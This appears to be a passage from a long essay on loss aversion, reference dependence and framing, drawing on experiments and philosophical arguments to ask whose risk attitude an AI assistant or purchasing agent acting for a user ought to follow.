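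If reflection brought the students closer to stable preferences, and didn't just make their answers more consistent within a session, their final answers should agree across the two sessions more than their first answers did. Final answers agreed only slightly more often, 72.2% of the time compared with 68.1% for first answers. For students who happened to face the same amounts of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. The students had removed nearly two-thirds of their inconsistencies within sessions, so most of the gain in consistency did not carry over into greater stability.

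Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how cautious the students were, using a standard family of utility curves in which a single number, relative risk aversion, measures how sharply the curve bends. A value of 0 means risk neutrality, 0.5 corresponds to square-root utility, and 1 to logarithmic utility. The typical student's initial answers implied a value of about 0.67. Someone with that value treats the gamble in the good position as worth about $159,000 a year, which is less than its average of $166,500 but more than the safe $150,000.

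Reflection did not systematically change this number, but it reduced the random variation around it by about 70%. The students' raw choices did become slightly bolder, which in the model comes from a decline in errors. Someone who prefers the bold option in most questions will mostly err towards caution, so fewer errors make their choices look bolder. The estimates are imprecise, and the model rules out risk neutrality by assumption, so the results do not prove that the remaining caution is a value. But they do count against the idea that people who think harder will move towards maximising average payoffs.

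One kind of inconsistency persisted, in which students chose differently at 50 after giving up the safe plan at 35 than when they faced the same choice without that history. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start of the first session and 14.2% at the end of the second. The $100,000 they had passed up may have served as a reference point. Benjamin and colleagues tested one model of this effect, which predicts that passing up a sure amount makes people more willing to take risks afterwards. About as many students became more cautious as became less cautious, so if there was a reference point, it did not affect everyone in the same way.

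### Risk attitudes without losses

These experiments concern attitudes to risk in general. Nielsen and Rehbeck's lotteries paid between $0 and $30, and every retirement plan left the student with money to spend. Since nobody could lose anything in the ordinary sense, λ could affect choices only if people compared a payment with some higher reference point. Benjamin and colleagues wanted to measure the attitude to large risks that matters for retirement, and they note that small gambles mainly reveal loss aversion instead.

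The axioms are also poorly suited to this purpose. Someone with a loss aversion coefficient of λ = 2 and a fixed reference point violates none of them, so the computer would find no conflict to show.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people chose between risky programmes described either as saving lives or as losing them. Benjamin and colleagues review two papers on this. Miller and Fagley found in 1991 that the effect of the wording disappeared when people had to write down reasons for their choice. Sieck and Yates found in three experiments in 1997 that it shrank but remained. These results suggest that some sensitivity to gains and losses comes from carelessness, but again they do not isolate λ, which cancels out when every outcome is a loss. Writing down reasons can also make some decisions worse, particularly those that depend on feelings people find hard to put into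 words.

A reflection test for loss aversion could use Kahneman's pair of problems. Most people refuse the $150/$100 gamble, but prefer to gamble when every amount is $100 lower. An assistant could show a user both of their answers, explain that the second problem is the first with $100 taken away, and ask whether the answers should differ. A user who then chose to gamble in both would have given up the original refusal. One who chose the sure option in both would have stayed cautious but stopped depending on a reference point. Keeping both answers would be the best evidence that the user cares about losses as such, provided they understood the explanation and weren't just tired of being asked. None of the experiments above ran this test.

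### Three ways to spot an improvable choice

Before asking someone to reconsider, a system has to decide which choices to ask about. In March 2026, Douglas Bernheim, Aldo Lucia, Kirby Nielsen and Charles Sprenger compared three ways of doing this. They call a choice "improvable" if a planner with the person's information and aims, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would have chosen differently. The term is broader than "mistake" because it includes sensible shortcuts.

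The most established method, characterisation assessment, tests whether the person understood the options. In the confidence method, people report how sure they are that they chose well. Pattern matching means looking for the same behaviour in a similar task where it is plainly wrong, as Oprea did with his riskless mirrors. All three serve only to exclude suspect choices from the evidence about what someone wants. Passing a test does not show that a choice was sound, so wrongly excluding a choice is a more serious error than missing a suspect one, which other tests may still catch.

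The main experiment had 999 participants, who each made 20 choices. For example, they might choose between $25 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. In another task, the researchers multiplied both chances by 0.2, so the choice was between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. Expected utility theory requires the same preference in both tasks, because scaling both chances equally cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. But people usually choose the larger prize more often in the scaled-down version, a pattern called the common ratio effect, which is related to the Allais pattern. Participants also did riskless versions in which they had to calculate fixed payments.

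| Method | Safe option chosen when the method flags the choice | Safe option chosen otherwise | What the method treats as suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the options | 67% | 75% | neither caution nor the common ratio effect |
| Confidence below 50 out of 100 | 43% | 78% | the absence of both |
| Pattern matching | does not flag single choices | does not flag single choices | the presence of both |

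To check understanding, the researchers had participants fill in the payments and probabilities of each option just before choosing. In the risky tasks, about 11% of these descriptions contained an error. Caution was slightly more common when the description was right, so misunderstanding did not explain it. But the check is narrow, because in the riskless tasks, where the right answer was known, it missed about a quarter of the plainly wrong choices.

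The other two methods would classify more choices as errors, but they disagree about which ones, so the result would depend on which method a system's designers picked. People felt less sure after choosing the gamble, so a system that relied on confidence would treat the bold choices as errors. Pattern matching would instead count the cautious choices as errors, because participants at first showed similar patterns in the riskless tasks.

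Bernheim and colleagues then asked 600 new participants why they had felt less than fully confident and gave them eight possible explanations, each illustrated with a story about a man choosing between two social events. Four of the explanations implied that the person could have decided better, for example because they had not understood the options or had not thought about what they wanted. The other four, which did not imply this, included being nearly indifferent, having more than one reasonable way to see the matter, and having chosen something that might turn out badly.

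For risky choices, participants gave their top rating to an explanation of the first kind in only 22% of cases and to one of the second kind in 87%. The figures overlap because of ties. In half of the cases, the top-rated explanation was that the chosen option was risky. For riskless choices, explanations that implied a poor decision received the top rating 52% of the time. When the researchers reworded the question to ask whether the choice was "actually your best decision", such explanations still received the top rating in only 38% of the risky cases.

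Pattern matching failed for a different reason, since the matching patterns faded once people realised a task involved no risk. Further experiments suggest that people also approached risky and riskless tasks differently. In one, 82% of participants reported doing some arithmetic in the riskless tasks, against 48% in the risky ones. Those who reported doing arithmetic chose the "safe" option 55% of the time in riskless tasks and 78% in risky ones.

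Some of the remaining errors seem to come from people distrusting their own arithmetic. Another experiment varied which of two fixed payments participants had to calculate. When option B paid more, they chose it 93% of the time if only option A needed a calculation, but 84% of the time if only B did. Avoiding an option because one may have miscalculated its payment is an error when the payment is certain, but this doesn't show whether avoiding a real risk is also an error.

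Bernheim and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods can yet be trusted to find the improvable choices that a check on understanding misses. They studied only gains, so they did not test whether the methods also disagree about loss aversion. The confidence method seems likely to go wrong with losses too, because someone who has accepted a bet that could lose them $100 has more reason to feel uneasy than someone who has declined it.

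### What an assistant can ask

"Are you sure?" is therefore a bad question for an assistant to ask. If it asked whenever a user seemed hesitant, it would challenge bold choices more often than cautious ones and push the user towards safety. If it asked only after refusals, because its designers regarded loss aversion as a bias, it would push the user towards risk. Benjamin and colleagues offer a better model. An assistant could question some acceptances as well as some refusals, include choices that gave no cause for concern, and make it as easy to keep an answer as to change it.

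It would help to check first that the user understands the bet. If they think the $150/$100 gamble could cost them $1,000, the assistant should correct them and not treat their refusal as evidence about λ. But it should not then accept the gamble for them, because they might well refuse it again.

If the user understands the bet but remains unsure, the assistant should ask why. If the user says "I may have got the sums wrong", the assistant can help check them, but "I might lose" only describes the risk and is no reason to think the decision was poor. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that researchers might reasonably exclude choices when people report doubts about whether they understood the options, but they are less confident that people can report subtler flaws in their own thinking.

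Pressure will remain a problem however carefully the assistant words its questions. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) identifies only a handful of recent experiments on whether people break axioms by mistake or on purpose, and describes both main approaches as involving some kind of education or "preaching". A user may defer to an assistant that is usually right about facts even when the question is about what the user wants. As a precaution, the assistant could ask again some weeks later without repeating the argument. The Cornell students' answers agreed only modestly between sessions, which suggests that many changes of mind would not last.

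### Whether losses hurt as much as people expect

The experience test avoids the problem of persuasion by looking at what happens after the choice. Let μ be the ratio between how bad a loss feels and how good an equal gain feels. If only feelings matter, the share of the extra weight on losses that counts for a person's welfare is

π = (μ − 1) / (λ − 1)

With λ = 2 and μ = 1.2, π is 0.2, and the $150/$100 gamble is worth 0.5×150 − 0.5×1.2×100 = +15. An assistant that counted only experienced utility would accept the gamble whenever μ was below 1.5, however large λ was, which makes measuring μ very important.

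In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Deborah Kermer, Erin Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) argued that loss aversion is a mistake in predicting feelings. In two studies, people predicted that losing money in a gambling task would affect their feelings more than winning the same amount. When people actually gambled, losses affected them less than they had predicted. Kermer and colleagues attributed the error to people underestimating how readily they would explain a loss away and overestimating how much they would dwell on it.

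If this holds generally, μ is close to 1 and most of λ is a bias. But the stakes were small, as they have to be in most laboratories, and students' reactions to small losses may be weak evidence of how people react to a loss that makes them late with the rent. The explanation also complicates the test, because someone who stops hurting by persuading themselves that a loss didn't matter may judge it no more accurately afterwards than they did when they dreaded it.

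### Rating scales

The result may also depend on how researchers ask about feelings. Peter McGraw, Jeff Larsen and colleagues, including Kahneman, argued in *Comparing Gains and Losses* (2010) that people tend to judge losses against other losses and gains against other gains. The same score can then stand for different amounts of feeling when given to a loss and to a gain, much as "tall" means different heights for a child and an adult.

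Suppose winning $50 produces 10 units of pleasure and losing $50 produces 15 units of distress. If each feeling is moderate for its kind, a person may rate both 4 out of 7. A researcher who compares the scores will conclude that μ is 1, when it is really 1.5. McGraw and colleagues found that losses had more impact than gains when the task encouraged people to compare the two directly. They found no such difference when the task discouraged comparison, particularly on scales that ran from negative to positive feelings.

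This could account for part of the gap between prediction and experience. People predicting how they will feel about winning and losing have both results in mind, while people who have just lost have only the loss in mind. But asking people to compare the two directly may lead them to report their belief that losses are worse rather than what they feel. McGraw and colleagues showed that finding no difference in ratings is weak evidence that feelings don't differ, but they could not show which task gives the true μ.

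In *Models of Affective Decision Making*, Caroline Charpentier and colleagues (2016) found that people's ratings of their feelings predicted their choices between gambles better than the amounts of money did. Losses did not produce stronger feelings than gains, but people gave their feelings about losses more weight when they chose. On a strict reading of the experience test, that extra weight is a bias, because it corresponds to no extra distress. It could equally be a considered policy of paying more attention to what might go wrong. The criticism about scales applies here too, because if people understated their feelings about losses, a model fitted to their ratings would need a larger weight on losses to compensate.

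### Income and recessions

Surveys can measure the effects of losses that experimenters could not impose. In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, Christopher Boyce, Alex Wood and colleagues (2013) used longitudinal data on 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the United Kingdom. A fall in income was associated with a larger change in well-being than a rise of the same size. The diminishing value of extra income did not explain the difference. Boyce and colleagues concluded that loss aversion also applies to losses people have experienced, so it is not only a mistake in predicting how losses will feel.

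Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, George Ward and colleagues (2018) found a similar asymmetry in whole economies. Reported well-being was more than twice as sensitive to negative growth as to positive growth. Their paper, *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, combined polls from more than 150 countries, a survey of 2.3 million Americans and four decades of European data.

The ratio is close to the λ of about 2 that many experiments find, but the two measure different things. Unlike losing $100 on a coin toss, a recession brings redundancies, fear of redundancy and cuts to public services, and it can lower the well-being of people whose own income has not changed. Individual income losses have the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone's pay often falls because they have become ill, lost a job or separated from a partner, and statistical adjustments can only partly separate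 the effect of losing money from the effect of its cause.

Unlike the gambling studies, the surveys ask people how their lives are going without drawing attention to a particular gain or loss, so respondents have less reason to rate losses only against other losses. The surveys are good evidence that a substantial loss of income hurts people more than an equal gain helps them. An assistant that manages someone's savings or helps them choose a job should take that seriously. For small bets, the evidence that people overestimate how much losing will hurt is more relevant, though the dispute about scales leaves the size of the overestimate uncertain.

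### Frames and feelings

Even a perfect measure of feelings would not settle which feelings an assistant should count. In Sugden's example of the €100 prize, someone who thinks of the money as already theirs will feel a loss if they gamble and win nothing. If they think of both options as chances to gain, the same result may feel like a mild disappointment. Both feelings are real and the person's finances are the same in either case, so the experience test would give two values of μ for one outcome and no way to choose between them.

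The test is also unreliable when the reference point rests on a mistake. A man who wrongly believes that his colleagues received a bonus may be miserable about his unchanged salary. His misery matters, but telling him the truth would be a better remedy than taking risks to win him a bonus.

People also care about more than feelings, as when a parent will not gamble with the rent money. Most people would not bet their eyesight, even at favourable odds, after learning that blind people adapt better than others expect. For choices like these, a low μ shows that the person would cope with the loss, not that they were wrong to avoid it.

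An assistant could still collect useful evidence about small, repeated risks. It could ask a user before each bet how they expect to feel about each result, ask again afterwards on the same scale, and have them compare any loss directly with an earlier gain. A user who saw that they had overestimated their distress ten times in a row might decide to accept more bets. However, the record would only include losses on bets the user accepted, and the bets they refused may be the ones whose losses would have hurt most.

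## The case for respecting reference dependence

A person could be right to guard against losses even if losses hurt no more than equal gains please. Someone who won't sell their late mother's ring would still refuse after learning that most people soon get over such a loss, because the refusal isn't based on a prediction of how sad they would be. Philosophers and economists have offered several accounts of what such a person is responding to, and some apply much better to a ring than to $100.

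### Loyalty to existing things

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of what already exists. He holds that people should sometimes keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with a more valuable one. Someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated the first statue only as a container for beauty. Cohen also holds that a thing can matter because of its special relation to a person, and that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

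In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses this idea to argue that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. In the Bible, Job loses his children and later has ten more. However wonderful the new children are, he has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. The same reasoning supports preferences that depend on the starting point. A town with an old oak has reason not to swap it for an equally fine beech, and if it had started with the beech, it would have had reason to keep the beech. The two preferences don't conflict, because the town never holds both at once.

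The reason to keep what exists can be outweighed, and it applies only to things that are worth keeping, not to everything that happens to be the status quo. In discussing whether favouring the status quo is arbitrary, Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, with new signs in place and every driver remembering the new rule. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left merely because Britain drives on it now.

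Loyalty may also be unnecessary to explain the statue. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, a 2021 paper, points out that someone who wants to maximise value can count a thing's history as part of its value. An old statue is then worth more than its looks alone, and a replacement has to be worth more than the total. The two accounts have much the same implications for a system that infers preferences, because both add a term for this particular statue to the reward function and neither needs a general rule that losses count double.

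*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) looks for a psychological source of the loyalty. People grow attached to things through familiarity, and breaking an attachment does harm that they should weigh against the benefits of a replacement. Perhaps we could remove this harm by training ourselves to feel less attached, but Quigley replies that a person who was always ready to trade up would probably be miserable. That is a good reason to keep some tendency to form attachments, but it doesn't show that any particular attachment is worth the benefits we give up to keep it.

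Attachment also changes slowly. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) imagines that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, has just turned into a Christian rock label. On Cohen's principle, people would have some reason to preserve the new version, provided it had value of its own, but no reason to restore the old one. Quigley's account handles this case better because people stay attached to the old college for a while and need time to grow attached to the new one. A model that moves the reference point as soon as someone's possessions change would miss this delay.

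Nebel's 2015 paper adds a more speculative argument for using the status quo as a standard of comparison. The philosopher Larry Temkin describes a series of lives, the first of which includes two years of terrible torture. In each later life, the pain lasts twice as long but is slightly milder, which seems worse than the life before. Yet the last life has only one extra mosquito bite a month, which seems far better than the torture. If "better than" can be circular like this, options may have no overall ranking, but each could still be better or worse than the status quo by some amount. But most people would sooner doubt one of the steps than give up consistent rankings, and comparing every option with the status quo doesn't require giving losses extra weight.

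### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect an irrational preference for the status quo. Someone who opposes changing something in either direction should explain why its present level is the best one, or at least why it is not worth leaving. They applied the test to people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences. Most of these people would also oppose lowering it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were just right.

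Loss aversion produces this pattern. Suppose an employee values an hour of free time at $20 and weighs losses of both time and money twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2). An employer offers $120 a week for four extra hours. The lost time is worth $80, which loss aversion doubles to $160, so the employee refuses. The employer then offers to cut four hours a week in exchange for $60 less pay. The lost pay counts as $120 and the time gained is worth $80, so the employee refuses again. Without loss aversion, the first change would have been worth $40 a week to the employee and the second $20.

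The employee can pass the test by giving reasons. Longer hours might mean missing dinner with the children, and lower pay might mean leaving the house they grew up in. Nebel argues that Cohen's principle supplies such reasons, because changes in either direction can damage something worth keeping. Costs of switching and uncertainty about the alternative are also good reasons. An employee who can name no such reason may well be biased, although Nebel stresses that failing the test is only evidence of bias.

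Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers that shows how strongly people can prefer what they already have. Some customers had a much more reliable supply than others, and the survey offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% kept their own service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. A household that dislikes power cuts but has lived with them for years may own a generator, and then a better supply really is worth less to it.

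### Why money is different

Nebel's 2021 paper includes a case that matters a great deal for the $150/$100 gamble. You pick up a $10 bill from the pavement just as another $10 bill flies out of your pocket and into the hand of the stranger who dropped the first one. Neither of you has anything to regret, because a $10 bill is useful only for what it can buy, and any other $10 bill can buy the same things.

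Cohen's argument therefore does not support loss aversion about money itself. If dollars are interchangeable, there is no reason to value the $100 someone already has more than the next $100 they might win. The argument supports a premium on certain homes, relationships and keepsakes, and the premium should vary from one thing to another. An owner might refuse $340,000 for a house that they would not pay $300,000 to buy, yet happily sell a second property at the market price. A single λ fitted to the first decision would predict the second badly.

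Experiments with mugs fall between these cases. In one that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap, but about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have become emotionally attached to their items, and don't regard such attachment as irrational. If Quigley is right that attachment comes from familiarity, a few minutes should not produce much of it. In *Escaping Paternalism*, which Bryan Caplan reviewed on Econlib in 2020, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman similarly complain that experimenters usually test people within minutes of handing over the mug, so the results don't show whether attachment would grow or fade over weeks of ownership. On either reading, these studies are poor evidence about how people feel about their homes.

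### Losses that break plans

People sign leases, make promises and choose schools on the assumption that their money will still be there. A loss can upset these plans in a way that a missed gain usually can't.

Take someone who has $1,020 in the bank and must pay $950 in rent tomorrow, with a $75 charge for paying late. They value money linearly and have no loss aversion. If they lose $100 on the usual gamble, they will also incur the charge, so the gamble is worth

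0.5×150 − 0.5×(100 + 75) = −12.5

and they refuse. They would need a possible win of more than $175 to accept, so a learner that saw only the bet would infer a λ of 1.75.

With that λ, the learner would make wrong predictions about other bets. The tenant would accept an even chance of winning $75 or losing $50, because the bet is worth +12.5 and the $970 left after a loss would still cover the rent. With λ = 1.75, the learner would value the bet at −6.25 and predict a refusal. The tenant's caution would also disappear if the landlord waived the charge.

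The same plan can make someone bold. A neighbour who has only $870 will have to pay the charge unless they find another $80. An even chance of winning $80 or losing $100 loses $10 on average, but to them it is worth

0.5×(80 + 75) − 0.5×100 = +27.5

A learner that ignored the rent would conclude that the neighbour cares less about losses than about gains. If the outcomes include whether the rent gets paid on time, ordinary expected utility explains both people's choices without a loss-aversion coefficient λ.

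Broken plans therefore justify a good deal of caution, but they don't justify a dislike of loss as such. Defending λ on these grounds amounts to asking for a fuller description of the outcomes. A system may lack information about the rent, and λ may then be a useful stand-in for all the consequences missing from its data. The stand-in should be temporary, since the user could supply the dates and amounts those consequences depend on.

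Some of what a loss destroys is harder to price than a late fee. Persad (2014), in *When, and How, Should Cognitive Bias Matter to Law?*, mentions the view, associated with Hegel and the legal scholar Margaret Radin, that property can become bound up with a person's sense of who they are. A carpenter who loses the tools they have used for thirty years may lose part of that sense, even if insurance pays for better ones. The reference point can also be a plan that someone has invested themselves in. Quigley's example is someone who has spent years designing a dream home. Building them a different house of slightly greater value would be a poor gift, even if they would eventually come to like it more.

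An entitlement can matter in a similar way. Someone who has $100 stolen and someone who doesn't receive a $100 gift both have $100 less than they might have had, but only the first has been wronged. A system that records both as "$100 less" omits that difference. Doubling the weight on every loss would not fix this, because it would still treat a stolen $100 the same as $100 lost in a fair bet.

### Choosing by one's own lights

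Rizzo and Whitman defend loss aversion more directly. In a passage that Caplan quotes, they compare it to caring about the non-financial aspects of a job, which economists have long accepted as a matter of taste. Some people attach value to changes in their wealth and care more about losses than gains, and that taste counts even if others don't share it.

Rizzo and Whitman also accuse paternalists of choosing whichever measure of value suits them. Suppose workers would pay $500 to gain a week's holiday but would demand $1,000 to give one up, and the holiday costs them $700 in wages. A rule that gives everyone the holiday by default helps them if the higher figure is correct, but makes them worse off if that figure comes from a bias. Rizzo and Whitman argue that supporters of such rules rely on the higher figure, even though behavioural economists tend to regard the lower one as sound. The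 fact that workers keep the holiday once they have it doesn't prove that the rule helps them, if they keep it because of an irrational attachment to the status quo. This argument exposes an inconsistency among paternalists, but it doesn't show which figure is right.

Nebel's 2015 paper gives the position some philosophical support. Many economists think that preferences can be irrational only by the person's own standards, for instance because they are uninformed or arbitrary. But people favour the status quo even when they know just as much about the alternatives. Stipulating that an ideally rational person would ignore which option is the status quo assumes the conclusion. And calling the preference arbitrary implies that nothing about the options justifies it, which is a claim about what is worth wanting. Persad makes a similar point about the word "bias". Psychologists often use "error"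 for any departure from a model's predictions, but a departure is a mistake only if people ought to follow the model.

Caplan objects that this permits too much. He loves his children although he knows he would have loved different children just as much, and he sees nothing irrational in that, but he would think it silly to love a particular bag of peaches in the same way. He admits that he can't formally model the difference. Cohen and Nebel partly explain it, since children matter for their own sake and peaches are for eating. But this explanation appeals to a standard of what is worth caring about, which Rizzo and Whitman's position rules out.

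People who have adapted to mistreatment raise a more serious problem. Nebel discusses Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife who has learned to want no more than she has. Cohen's principle doesn't protect her situation, because domination is not valuable. Anyone who accepts every preference as it stands has to count her contentment as a reason to leave things alone, but can still deny that an official or a machine should decide for her.

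Robert Sugden doubts that people have a true preference behind inconsistent choices, and the opportunity criterion he proposed in 2004 doesn't require deciding which preferences are sound. According to the criterion, it is good for people to have more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, even if what they want changes from one moment to the next. It assumes a responsible person, who treats each of their choices as their own and doesn't ask to be rescued from the results. An assistant that presents the $150/$100 gamble and carries out the user's answer gives the user the opportunity to accept or refuse. Accepting on the user's behalf would take away the opportunity to refuse, however good the bet is.

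The criterion is least attractive when someone else controls the description. Recall the person who has won a choice between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. With λ = 2, they will pay €10 to swap the €100 for the gamble if they see both as prizes, since the gamble minus the fee is worth

0.5×240 − 0.5×2×10 = 110

A trader then encourages them to think of the €100 as money they already had. The gamble is now worth −25 to them, and paying €10 to swap back is worth −20, so they pay again. They have spent €20 to return to where they started. They had a real choice at every step, and Sugden's responsible person would take responsibility for the result. Most people would want an adviser to step in, at least by pointing out that the trades lead back to the start.

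Even if we accept the criterion in full, it only requires an assistant to leave the choice with the user. It doesn't establish how bad a loss is or give a reason to include λ in an estimate of the user's welfare, and it is little help when the assistant can't ask the user.

### The disease problem

Some choices depend on a reference point that exists only in the wording. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between programmes A and B, and another between C and D. Bostrom and Ord report the results:

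| Programme | What will happen | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | one-third chance that 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | one-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so A and C appear to be the same programme, as do B and D. Yet support for the certain result fell from 72% for A to 22% for C.

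Bostrom and Ord use the problem to illustrate loss aversion, but λ can't explain the switch, because it multiplies the value of both options in the second pair equally. Prospect theory's value curve can explain it. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, saving 200 people is worth 38% as much as saving 600, so it beats a one-third chance of saving all 600. The deaths of 400 are 70% as bad as the deaths of 600, so they are worse than a two-thirds chance of losing all 600. The problem therefore casts doubt on reference dependence in general, and so on λ as well.

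If every reference point is part of what people value, then the certain programme is better under one description and worse under the other. That is very hard to accept, since the same people live and die under both. A health minister who followed the majority each time would choose a different programme depending on the memo's wording.

Dreisbach and Guevara (2019) deny that the two descriptions are equivalent. Richard Yetter Chappell (2017), in *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects*, takes their basic idea to be that saying 400 people will die suggests a different causal story from saying 200 will be saved. A reader told that 400 will die if officials adopt programme C might suppose that the programme itself kills some of them. Many people think it is worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them, so they could consistently choose A in the first pair and reject C in the second. Colombo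 (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, also argues that the usual explanation in terms of losses and forgone gains is not the only one that fits the data.

The description of programme A also leaves out the remaining 400 people, so a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. If the same reader takes programme C to mean that at least 400 will die, then A is better than C on that reading. An experimenter could close these gaps by stating that the disease causes every death and giving the numbers of both survivors and deaths in each version. If people's choices then stopped changing between versions, their original answers would have been reasonable responses to different information.

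This defence makes the participants look better, but it does little to support reference dependence. If people reject C because they think it kills, they are responding to a difference between the outcomes, and a good description would include that difference. As with the rent, the fuller description explains the choice without appealing to a reference point.

Nor will it cover every case. Bostrom and Ord report that credit card companies lobbied for shops to call the difference between card and cash prices a "cash discount" and not a surcharge. Suppose an item costs $100 in cash and $103 by card, and using the card is worth $4 to a customer with λ = 2. If the $3 difference is called a discount, they will use the card, because $4 is more than the $3 they give up. If it is called a surcharge, it counts as a $6 loss and they will pay cash. Nobody could read a different causal story into the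 label. In another study that Bostrom and Ord cite, doctors and patients changed their preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer depending on whether they saw survival or death rates. Both rates carry the same information, and a patient could get the wrong treatment because of a choice of words.

### Reference points in a life and in the wording

The arguments for respecting reference dependence are strongest when the reference point is a fact about the person's life, such as the house they live in, the rent they owe or the work they have put into a plan. Changing such a fact changes what the person stands to lose, but changing only the wording, as with the surcharge, does not. A preference that reverses with the wording can't be a guide to what is better for them.

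Options a person doesn't choose can matter too, even if they look irrelevant. Persad describes Sen's example of a polite guest who takes a medium slice of cake when a large one is on the plate, but takes a small slice when the medium one is the largest. Someone may also be happy to go to a new friend's tea party until the friend offers cocaine as an alternative. The large slice makes the medium one a modest choice, and the offer of cocaine reveals something about the friend. Sen distinguishes these cases from framing, in which essentially the same decision appears in a different form.

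That distinction depends on a judgment about which differences count. In *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999), Frederic Schick asks whether it is irrational to value situations by the gains and losses they offer. According to Nebel, Schick's answer lets people treat one outcome as two if they see it in two ways. Nebel objects that this would excuse almost every framing effect. He thinks only a view about what people have reason to care about can settle which descriptions are worth separating. A preference learner also needs such a view, and can't get it from the choices it observes.

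Wording also deserves some attention when it changes what a person believes or feels. A patient who hears only about deaths may be more afraid, which is a real harm, but the doctor can reduce that fear by explaining both the survival and death rates, without changing the treatment.

A person's bank balance is a fact and doesn't depend on how a gamble is worded, so the objection to framing doesn't automatically discredit their refusal of an even chance to win $150 or lose $100. Kahneman's rewording of the gamble in terms of total wealth can test whether the wording caused the refusal. If a user with $20,000 refuses the usual version but accepts an even chance of ending up with $20,150 or $19,900, the refusal came from the wording and is weak evidence of what they value.

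A user who refuses both versions is harder to classify. Suppose they have no bills due and no particular use for the $100. Cohen's principle doesn't apply to money, and no plan is at risk. They may still be reasonable if, as Thoma argues, rationality permits more than one attitude to risk, and on Sugden's view the decision is theirs in any case. These are good reasons not to call the refusal a mistake, but they don't show that losing the $100 would be twice as bad for the user as winning $100 would be good.

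## Whose risk attitude an AI system should act on

Even if refusing the $150/$100 gamble isn't a mistake, an agent acting for the user still has to decide how to handle risks the user never sees. Personal AI agents now buy things through their users' accounts, and many ordinary purchases involve a small gamble.

Suppose an agent books a $240 flight, and the user has a 20% chance of having to cancel and lose the fare. Insurance that would refund the fare costs $60. The average loss without it is 0.2 × 240 = $48, so a risk-neutral agent would not buy it. A user with λ = 2 counts losses double, which makes the risk as bad as losing $96, so they may want the insurance if they see the $60 as ordinary spending. If paying the $60 also feels like a loss, it counts as $120, and they would rather take the risk. An agent that has learned λ from bets therefore can't yet predict whether this user would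 buy the insurance. Even if it could, that would not settle whether the agent should buy it for them.

### The moral proxy problem

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes AI systems that decide on people's behalf as "moral proxies" and calls the question of whom they stand in for the "moral proxy problem". They could stand in for the individual user, for whoever would have made the decision before the system existed, or for the designer or regulator, who decides how thousands of copies will behave.

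One of Thoma's examples is a rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody, which is 1.5 lives on average. She expects that many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, even with time to think, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. A system standing in for one coordinator should be able to choose the same way.

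A designer has to settle many such cases at once. Over 100 of them, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average, with a probability below 0.5% of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks it would then be unreasonable to prefer always choosing the certain rescue. The standard approach to designing AI agents makes them risk neutral. Risk neutrality therefore suits a system that stands in for its designer better than one that stands in for its user.

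The number of cases this takes depends on how much better the risky option is. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 lives on average. After 100 such cases, the risky rule would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one. It would take roughly 27,000 cases to bring that chance down to 1%.

### One gamble and a hundred gambles

If someone takes the $150/$100 gamble 100 times, with a separate coin flip each time, the average total gain is 100 × $25 = $2,500. The series loses money only if fewer than 40 gambles win, because 40 wins and 60 losses break even (40 × $150 = 60 × $100). The chance of fewer than 40 wins is about 1.8%.

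Someone with λ = 2 who judges each gamble separately refuses all 100. If they judge only the final total, the series is worth about $2,490 to them, because an overall loss is so unlikely that doubling its weight hardly matters. Judging by the total, they would be indifferent to two gambles and would accept three. Their choices change with the number of gambles they consider together, even though their λ stays the same.

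The economist Paul Samuelson described a similar case. Thoma notes that people often refuse a single risk but accept a long series of them, and that this is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. In the rescue example, nobody is inconsistent, because the coordinator makes one choice and the designer makes the whole series.

A user with a shopping agent may dislike risking $240 on one flight, yet be glad to go without cover on 50 flights, which would save $600 on average but carry about a 19% chance of leaving them worse off. The agent then has to choose which preference to follow.

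Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, expect that agents could make series of similar bets more common, giving people less reason to be cautious about each one. Their example is an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $750, which many people would refuse once but accept 100 times. The average gain is $125 a bet, not the $250 they give, and the chance of an overall loss after 100 bets is about 7%.

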